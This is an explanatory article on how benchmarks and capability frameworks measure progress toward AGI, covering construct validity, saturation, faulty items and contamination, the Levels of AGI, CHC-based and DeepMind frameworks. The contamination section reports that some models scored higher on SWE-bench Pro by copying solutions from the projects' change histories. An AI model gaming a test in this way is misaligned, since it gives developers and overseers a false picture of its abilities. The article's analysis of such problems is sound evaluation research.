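# Capability frameworks and benchmarks for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence

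## What a benchmark contains and what a capability framework contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in an article on military technology, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it among computer scientists from 2001. Researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) compares nine well-known definitions. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Legg defines it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Researchers have to settle such points before they can use a test result to measure progress toward AGI.

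A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers run it on many systems and compare the scores. A capability framework is a document that specifies which abilities to test, how to test them, which people to compare the system with and how to combine the results.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of items, correct answers, a rule for scoring responses against those answers, and the published scores of the systems that have taken it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) describe a benchmark as a combination of data and metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods, so a set of questions that only its makers use would not qualify. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) updates their definition to include tests that involve interaction with people and to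 require that the test data be separate from the system's training data.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, is a simple example of a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, uses it to show how a benchmark's parts fit together. The phenomenon it is meant to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to the word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the answer is identical to the stored one. Someone then makes a claim based on the score. Anyone can inspect the problems and the metric, but it takes an argument to get from a score on word problems to a claim about reasoning.

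The benchmark format came from engineering. In the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, promoted what became the Common Task Framework: public training data, competitors working on the same task, and a referee who scores their entries. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation could then test ideas every hour instead of getting results twice a year. These tasks were narrow and practical, and a good test only had to resemble the job. Raji and colleagues object to the later use of this format for "general" vision or language understanding, where there is no particular job to compare the test with.

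A benchmark score is the share of a particular set of items that a system got right under a particular scoring rule. Most readers infer more from it than that. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Two systems can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence to conclude that they differ in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy also has to account for chance in which questions the makers included. Inferring a hidden property such as reasoning from performance on one kind of question is a larger step still. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats this step as prior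 to all the statistics, because a more precise estimate of performance on the questions doesn't help if that performance does not carry over to the property.

### What a memory quiz would and would not measure

Suppose a research group writes a memory quiz with 200 items. Each item has a short invented story, a page of unrelated text and a question about one detail of the story, such as the name of the baker or the date of the flood. A program checks whether the response exactly matches a stored answer. One system gets 184 items right and scores 92%. If the 200 items are a random sample of all the items one could write this way, the usual formula for sampling error puts the system's accuracy on all such items between about 88% and 96%. The score and the range would be calculated the same way even if the quiz had nothing to do with memory.

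The ability that the makers want to measure, here memory, is called the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct rather than something else.

The quiz covers only a small part of memory, a fault that psychologists call construct underrepresentation. When the question arrives, the story is still in the system's context window, the text that a language model can take in at once, so the system doesn't need to have stored it. A person who read the story a week earlier would. A system could score 100% and still be unable to retain anything between sessions, learn a procedure, or remember an errand at the right time.

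The score also depends on things other than memory. A system that writes "3 March" where the answer key has "March 3" loses the point even though it retained the date. This is a realistic concern because 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues use exact matching at least in part. A longer quiz would not fix the problem, because a habit of writing dates the other way round affects many items in the same direction. Using 2,000 questions would make the estimate more precise, but it would still mix the effect of date format with memory.

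Researchers look for evidence of construct validity partly in correlations, an approach that goes back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Across many systems, scores on the quiz should rise and fall with scores on other memory tests (convergent validity) and agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities, such as arithmetic (discriminant validity). Such evidence helps but is not conclusive, because, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, quite different arrangements of underlying abilities can produce the same correlations. For instance, the scores might reflect two related abilities or one general ability that affects all the scores.

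Contamination is the presence of test items or close copies in a system's training data. Suppose the group puts its quiz on a public website and the next model trains on a copy. That model can name the baker without reading the story, which an evaluator could discover by asking the questions without the stories. The model is still answering from memory, but it is remembering its training data, and the group wanted to know whether it can remember a new story. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose makers keep the items private so that nobody can train systems on them, though this does not make a narrow quiz any broader. If the group had published 100 questions and kept the other 100 private, a much lower score on the private half would have suggested contamination.

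A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical noise expected in that gap. They call the result R and define their saturation index as exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise.

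Suppose the best model on the memory quiz now gets 196 questions right and the fifth best gets 192, a gap of two percentage points. To keep very large test sets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, here about 14. The expected noise is then 6.4 points, R is 0.31 and the index is 0.91, in the band they label "very high". With the full 200 items in the formula, the noise falls to 1.7 points and the index to 0.25, which they label "low". The gap is too small to be statistically significant either way. The labels depend a good deal on this choice, and when Akhtar and colleagues made the same switch across 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same band. The ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the index is more useful for ranking benchmarks than for judging any one of them.

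They also distinguish saturation from stagnation. If the five best models all scored around 60% on the quiz, the quiz could not tell them apart, but there would still be plenty of room for improvement, and a new kind of model might spread the scores out again. The index alone does not separate the two cases because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so one has to look at the scores as well.

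### Six questions

Even a private, unsaturated and well-validated memory quiz would test only memory. Drawing a conclusion about AGI from its results requires answering six further questions, and a capability framework is an attempt to answer them. The table lists these questions alongside what a typical test set provides. The percentages come from the review by Bean and colleagues.

| Question | What a typical test set supplies |
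|---|---|
| Which abilities must a general intelligence have? | A name for the ability under test and usually a definition (78.2%), though 47.8% of the definitions are contested. No list of the other abilities. |
| Which tasks show each ability? | Its own items. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. |
| Which people does the system have to match? | Often nobody: 32.4% include a comparison with a human baseline, the scores of a defined group of people on the same tasks. |
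| Under what conditions do the system and the people take the test? | Instructions and an answer format for the system. Conditions for people arise only where there is a human baseline. |
| How do the results combine? | Typically an average over the items. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. |
| What result would count as AGI? | None. A perfect score means that every item was right. |

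These percentages are rough because they cover papers from leading conferences only up to 2024, which leaves out the benchmarks of the past two years, and because agreement was only moderate when two reviewers read the same paper. Some of the blanks in the table are not flaws, since a test of SQL queries, for example, does not need to define AGI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied draft guidance in January 2026, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, and acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective.

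### Three frameworks

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented "Levels of AGI", a framework meant to give researchers and policymakers a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress. It sorts systems by performance, on a scale from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and by generality, the breadth of tasks on which they reach a given level.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a numerical measure of AGI, a term whose meaning has shifted. They define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and they take their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchical model of human cognitive abilities derived from statistical analysis of ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of an AGI Score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

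The newest of the three, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 16 March 2026), also comes from Google DeepMind and shares several authors with the first. It proposes ten faculties and a procedure for testing them, with the aim of showing how far systems are from human cognitive capabilities. The procedure produces a cognitive profile, which gives a system's results for each ability instead of a single number.

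### A difference of degree

Two of these documents are explicitly not benchmarks. Morris and colleagues write that they "do not propose a benchmark" and want to clarify what a benchmark should attempt to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their definition is "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset" and specifies a large collection of tasks, which anyone can assess by hand.

Benchmarks and capability frameworks overlap. One can define a task by describing it or by collecting examples of it, a distinction that Raji and colleagues take from the linguist David Schlangen, and most documents do some of both. Levels of AGI is almost entirely description. It requires a "Competent" AGI to reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, but does not specify the tasks or what proportion of them a system must master. Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT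 of 2023 at "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI, but call such placements approximate because an unambiguous one would need a standardized set of tests.

*A Definition of AGI* goes further toward a test. It includes sample questions for general knowledge, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete or what defines a positive externality. It usually treats success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for solving a task, and it invites evaluators to use the best tests available at the time. Evaluators can therefore replace a dataset once it is saturated, but two careful graders can also reach different totals for the same system, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. The 57% for GPT-5 thus depends partly on the evaluators' choices, whereas anyone could reproduce the 92% on the memory quiz by running the same program on the same answers.

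The 2026 framework includes a protocol in which evaluators give the system private tasks that an independent party has checked, have a large sample of adults do the same tasks under the same conditions, and plot the system's results against the distribution of human scores. The framework lacks a finished set of tasks. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient and report that they are building new ones with academic researchers. They also call the 2025 definition a benchmark, despite its disclaimer.

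Some benchmarks come with a theory, as the ARC-AGI puzzles do with François Chollet's account of intelligence. In 2022, Gary Marcus paired a definition of AGI with a small benchmark of five tasks, including understanding a film and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues thought it valuable to pair a definition with a test, but doubted that this one was comprehensive enough. They wrote that failing some of the tasks might show that a system is not an AGI, but that it was unclear whether passing all five would be sufficient.

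## What fixed test sets do well and how they stop being informative

Anyone could have tried Marcus's five tasks on a system and reported a failure, whatever the tasks left out. A list of levels or abilities can't be used this way until someone writes test items for it. Recent claims in mathematics show why it matters that failures can be reported. Between May and August 2026, OpenAI and others announced that AI systems had settled several open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Outsiders often cannot tell how many problems the systems attempted, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped.

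Adamczewski and Bloom respond with a fixed set of 68 conjectures, most posed by Paul Erdős and all open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no human help. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. The two solutions would have been striking if announced alone, but the 66 failures are also on record, so readers can calculate Astra's success rate, 3%.

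After the first run, testing another system on an automatically scored benchmark takes almost no labour. It is usually cheap as well, though the hardest tests are an exception. Astra's run through the 68 conjectures cost about $20,000. By contrast, First Proof, a project described by Adamczewski and Bloom, relies on experts to grade proofs written in ordinary prose. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, and the organizers would need to repeat that work for every new system.

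Other people can repeat a measurement made with a fixed test set. Before testing other models on a coding benchmark, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, checked its set-up by reproducing the figures OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, according to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A score can also prove a prediction wrong, even one made by the test's maker. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems in its puzzle games, but it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, in one test set-up, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels.

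A framework without tests has none of these advantages. If two evaluators use Levels of AGI and place the same system at different levels, they may disagree about the system, about which tasks count, or about how strictly to grade, and they have no shared test results to check. A forecast that no system will be "Competent" by 2028 can't be settled until someone chooses the tasks.

### Saturation

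FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in under two years. More than 60 mathematicians contributed unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. In the benchmark's announcement, *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that none of the six models they tested solved more than 2% of the problems. The best models already scored above 90% on two older tests, GSM8K and MATH.

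Tier 4, an extension of FrontierMath with 50 research-level problems, followed in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the problem set with a corrected version, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Astra scored 97.6% in September, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

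Epoch normally scores models on the problems it has not published, which are 41 of the 43 in the corrected Tier 4. Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of those 41, so a model that is much better at mathematics could beat it by only one problem.

Humanity's Last Exam was also created to be harder than an existing test, after models passed 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It has 2,500 public questions and a private set for checking overfitting. Its developers tried each question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer, as the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* explains. At launch in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%.

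That rule guaranteed low scores at launch, however close the models were to human experts, so the launch scores are a poor starting point for a trend. Later scores are hard to compare with them because test conditions vary. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* points out that the official leaderboard leaves out models that use tools such as web search, and that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part. A "latest score" means little unless the report states whether the model used tools and whether it took the full exam or only the text part.

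Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also lets through questions whose stored answers are mistaken, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Human reviewers then have to catch these mistakes.

### Faulty items

Reviewers miss more of these mistakes than benchmark makers have assumed. The best-documented cases come from coding. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code as it stood before the fix, writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 of these problems, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified.

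By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the hidden tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which did not appear in the problem description, so a working fix with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

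The 59.4% figure covers only the problems the engineers examined, all of which a strong model had trouble with. They found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The same faults mattered much less when the best model solved a third of the problems, because faulty items make up a growing share of the remaining failures as models improve.

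OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two separate checks of the tasks. In the first, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task. The first check found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the second found 249 (34.1%), from which OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks could not be solved.

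The 80.3% score would be impossible if no model could pass any of the 30% of tasks that are broken, because the maximum would then be 70%. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, but the engineers gave that as the main problem for only 9.4% of the benchmark. Models must therefore also have passed some tasks that the engineers considered misleading, underspecified or too strict. They could have passed some of these by correctly guessing an unstated requirement or by remembering the original code.

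FrontierMath also turned out to have more errors than Epoch AI first estimated. In 2024, second reviews of a random subsample suggested that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After humans reviewed the flags, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes, including 12 corrections and seven removals in Tier 4.

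Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. The old version therefore worked about as well for choosing the best model, but it made models look further from solving such problems than they were. The rise from GPT-5 Pro's 13% to Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 reflects both improved models and the corrected answer key.

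### Contamination

The SWE-bench Verified audit also looked for contamination, which OpenAI suspected after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only` that its description did not clearly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software project involved, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem and its official solution, and 15 turns per task to elicit details that the model could have learned only in training. A second model rated how much each model revealed, and a further check excluded strong cases in which GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or solutions. Given only a task's identification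 number, Gemini produced the exact change to a rule for usernames, and Opus quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but weaker evidence about their scores, because OpenAI does not estimate how many points the exposure added. OpenAI also competes with the other two companies on this benchmark, although it published the transcripts and found the problem in its own models first. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

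Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, describe a slower form of contamination that can happen without leaked answers. Developers try many methods on a popular benchmark and keep those that raise the score. Bean and colleagues argue that, after enough rounds, the remaining methods suit that benchmark in particular.

Private problems help to detect leaks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones, the reverse of what leaked answers would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the withheld ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and Tier 4 has so few problems that only a large leak would have been detectable.

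A model can also find an answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. When Cursor blocked those histories and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. These figures are second-hand, and Cursor has its own model to promote, but they suggest that this kind of cheating can raise a score by more than the usual gap between leading models.

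### Narrow coverage

Even a flawless, private and difficult test covers only the tasks it includes. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms such as the Tall Hall and the Carrot Room, and a last door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

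Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for "general" abilities are limited collections treated as if they were comprehensive. ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers used as a test of general visual recognition, took its categories from an English dictionary database built for other purposes. About 45% of its images came from the United States, and only around 1% each from China and India. The makers of GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", asked colleagues for ideas and cut the 30 proposals to eight or nine tasks, largely by practical criteria such as licensing and file format. All the tasks are in English. A high score shows that a system can handle the tasks in the benchmark, but Microsoft described one on GLUE's successor as "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can stand for general ability, and that adding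 more tasks or data would not change this.

Finiteness alone seems too weak a basis for this conclusion. A poll of a thousand voters can describe an electorate because the pollster knows who belongs to it and draws people at random. But nobody has a list of everything "language understanding" includes, so there is nothing to draw a sample from. Raji and colleagues write that they would expect the tasks in tests of general cognitive abilities to be chosen systematically or from a theory of those abilities. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-described jobs and studying broader abilities by other means, such as analysing errors or removing parts of a system to see what changes.

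Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found a weakness in almost every one. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them by keyword to 2,189. A small language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts selected the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks, while 27.0% relied partly on data that happened to be available. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

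Convenient data can distort a test in ways that are easy to overlook. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built from AIME problems could easily miss that a model struggles with large numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend eight practices, including defining the ability precisely, testing separately for skills that might interfere, sampling representatively and analysing errors. Applying these to GSM8K, they conclude that it is generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably inflated later scores.

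### From "solved" to "able"

Solving a benchmark doesn't prove that a model has the ability being tested, though people often infer that it does. Astra's results on two sets of research-level mathematics are fairly direct evidence of this. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 3% on the Erdős set. Anyone who took the first score as proof that AI could do research mathematics would have expected a much higher score on the second.

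Every Tier 4 problem has a known answer that a program can check, whereas no one had resolved the Erdős conjectures. Astra also had to write its proofs in Lean, whose library lacks some standard results, so it could have found a correct argument and failed to formalize it within the budget. It did better with more money, resolving five of the 68 conjectures over many less systematic attempts that cost more than $220,000 in all. Tier 4 was a reasonable guide to which model was strongest, since only Astra resolved any conjectures, but Claude Fable 5 resolved none despite scoring 88% on Tier 4.

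The inference is even weaker across fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* places Astra first in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In the tables OpenAI published with the model, Astra came last among the listed models on Humanity's Last Exam, according to the consultancy noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a cybersecurity benchmark, its score fell from 100% to 39% when the test was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have memorized those vulnerabilities, or the new items may be harder.

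*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which presents Humanity's Last Exam, states that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on "closed-ended academic questions". A broader claim needs broader evidence, such as agreement among several tests of the same ability. Low scores also need caution because a test can reject correct solutions, as happened in SWE-bench Verified.

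### Replacing worn-out tests

Benchmark builders can reply that none of this is a defect of the method. Tests become too easy as systems improve, and people then write harder ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes Humanity's Last Exam as a response to scores above 90% on older tests, and the Erdős set was released just as Tier 4 was running out of unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom have also planned for the set's conjectures to be resolved. Evaluators can drop each resolved conjecture for models trained after the date it was resolved, and compare all models on the rest. Better models also help maintain the tests, since AI reviewers found many of the faults in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro.

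The reply is convincing when the aim is to rank the newest systems. The Erdős set separated Astra from four other strong models, which Tier 4 could hardly have done for much longer. But a new test is not always better than the one it replaces. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor for less than five months, partly because its makers had drawn the tasks from software projects in much the same way as before, and the tasks had the same kinds of fault. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing.

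Replacing a test also does little to measure the distance to AGI. A score of 3% on the new test is not on the same scale as 97.6% on the old one, and builders choose the next test largely because current systems fail it and a program can grade it. As Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge, a system that resolved all 68 conjectures would still not have shown that it could find a question worth asking, which many mathematicians consider the harder part of research. A test of question-finding would be much harder to score, and builders have little reason to attempt one unless somebody has first decided that general intelligence requires that ability.

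## Choosing which abilities to test

Of the three frameworks, only the one by Burnell and colleagues includes an ability close to finding research questions, "knowledge discovery", which is the ability to generate new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions. Hendrycks and colleagues include no such ability, which fits their aim of testing what well-educated adults can commonly do. Morris and colleagues give a few examples of abilities but concentrate on principles for choosing them. Morris and colleagues started from earlier definitions of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues from the statistics of human test scores, and Burnell and colleagues from broader research on cognition.

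### Six principles

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the nine definitions they compared:

1. Define AGI by what a system can do, not by the processes inside it.
2. Consider both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones.
4. Judge a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. Use realistic tasks that people value.
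6. Describe stages on the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

The principles about performance and stages led to the scale from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". The other four settle what to test.

Since only capabilities count, an AGI doesn't have to be conscious, have feelings or think the way people do. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out on practical grounds, because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious but can observe whether it completes a task. They allow that later definitions might include measures of internal processes if researchers learn to interpret what happens inside models.

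Morris and colleagues think physical skill makes a system more general but is not a requirement for AGI. Most of the definitions they compared concern non-physical tasks, and robots lag behind software. A system could therefore fail Marcus's cooking task and still be an AGI. They leave open whether a system needs a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world. If it does, a body would matter because it would help the system pass the cognitive tests.

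A definition based on how many workers AI has replaced would make AGI depend on laws and business decisions. If a system could do all of a tax adviser's work but the law reserved that work for people, its ability would still count under the principle of potential, even though it had replaced nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues also separate ability from economic effect. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

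Morris and colleagues call the use of realistic tasks ecological validity. They include tasks with social or artistic value as well as economic value, and they accept that using such tasks may mean giving up measures that are easy to automate. This principle conflicts to some extent with the methods of the other two groups. A test of how quickly someone notices a slight difference between two images may isolate one ability well, but few people value that task for its own sake. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate an ability so that evaluators can locate a weakness, and they recommend separate tests of complete jobs before anyone deploys a system.

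Metacognition usually means knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Morris and colleagues use the word more broadly and treat metacognition as a prerequisite for generality. They propose three kinds of metacognitive task: learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and understanding other people's mental states. They argue that learning matters because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every possible use. François Chollet goes further and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

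A system has to estimate its own chance of success to decide when to ask for help. Two systems that each answer 70% of medical questions correctly would get the same ordinary accuracy score. But if only one of them can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, a doctor using that system can check those answers and trust the rest.

Morris and colleagues do not decide whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks to reach a given level. Two evaluators could accept all of the paper's six principles and still disagree about which level to assign a system that writes excellent code but can't learn an unfamiliar board game.

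### Abilities derived from test scores

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed using factor analysis. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between test scores. A correlation of 0 means that scores on one test do not help predict scores on another, at least linearly, and a correlation of 1 means that one score exactly predicts the other.

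Suppose a thousand adults take four tests: vocabulary, general information, number series and pattern puzzles. Vocabulary correlates 0.70 with general information, number series correlates 0.70 with pattern puzzles, and every other pair correlates 0.40. People who do well on one test therefore tend to do well on the others, but the tests also form two pairs with stronger correlations.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden abilities that would produce this pattern. If the vocabulary and information tests both depend on one ability, knowledge, and each correlates 0.84 with it, the two tests should correlate 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.70, with each other, as they do. The same calculation works for the other two tests if both depend on a second ability, reasoning. A knowledge test and a reasoning test correlate only 0.40, which fits if the two abilities correlate 0.57, because 0.84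 × 0.57 × 0.84 is about 0.40. A still more general ability that contributes to both knowledge and reasoning could explain the 0.57 correlation.

The result is a hierarchy with specific abilities at the bottom, broad abilities above them and perhaps one general ability, known as *g*, at the top. John Carroll published the most influential version in 1993, after surveying decades of factor analyses. According to *Giftedness*, a 2026 review of theories of exceptional ability, his version has over 70 specific abilities, eight broad ones and *g*. The figures in the example are realistic, since people's broad abilities correlate at around 0.6 on average.

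The method can't identify abilities that the tests leave out or abilities that everyone has to the same degree, and both limitations matter for a definition of AGI. For example, nearly all adults understand that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. A test of this would show almost no differences between them, leaving almost no correlations to analyse, yet a machine could fail it. Covering the abilities people have in common therefore requires other evidence as well.

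Carroll and John Horn agreed less than the name "CHC theory" suggests. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated the name with them in 1999 to make communication easier while a publisher was developing two intelligence tests. McGrew, who worked on one of those tests and is also an author of *A Definition of AGI*, compares the result to an "arranged marriage". Carroll thought that *g* might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information, while Horn considered it a statistical abstraction. Both men disliked the impression that they had agreed on a single theory, and McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

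Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics cover much of what people learn at school. On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems that learned habits can't solve. Three abilities concern memory. Working memory holds and manipulates information for immediate use, long-term memory storage keeps new information, and long-term memory retrieval recalls stored information fluently and accurately, without making anything up. The remaining three are visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each broad ability contains narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, consists of deduction, induction, planning, theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) and adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's attempts).

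Carroll had eight broad abilities, and *Giftedness* describes a later version of CHC with 16. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their ten themselves rather than taking the number from the statistics. They left out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs.

"A Definition of AGI" tests narrow abilities because a system's strengths can mask its weaknesses, which the paper calls a "capability contortion". A language model that can't retain anything between sessions may still appear to remember a project if its user pastes the whole history into the context window each time. Web search can similarly conceal unreliable recall. A test of the finished work might miss both problems. But long contexts take a lot of computation to process, and weeks of accumulated experience eventually won't fit in them.

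### Faculties from cognitive science

Burnell and colleagues propose eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal, for example by planning or suppressing a habitual response. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

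Burnell and colleagues drew on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients as well as on test scores. Studies of patients can reveal divisions between abilities that correlations among healthy people's test scores might not. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia could still learn and retain a skill in analysing patterns. Burnell and colleagues cite this work for procedural learning (learning skills through practice), which they list separately from other kinds of learning.

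The appendix divides each faculty further. Under memory it has five abilities:

- Semantic memory holds facts that do not belong to a particular event. It includes commonsense knowledge, such as how objects behave when dropped, and specialist knowledge in fields such as law and medicine.
- Episodic memory concerns particular events, with sub-abilities for what one saw or heard, the order in which things happened and where they were.
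- Procedural memory retains the patterns of action that a skill requires.
- Prospective memory means remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk when one reaches the shop.
- Forgetting removes information that is outdated, wrong or irrelevant.

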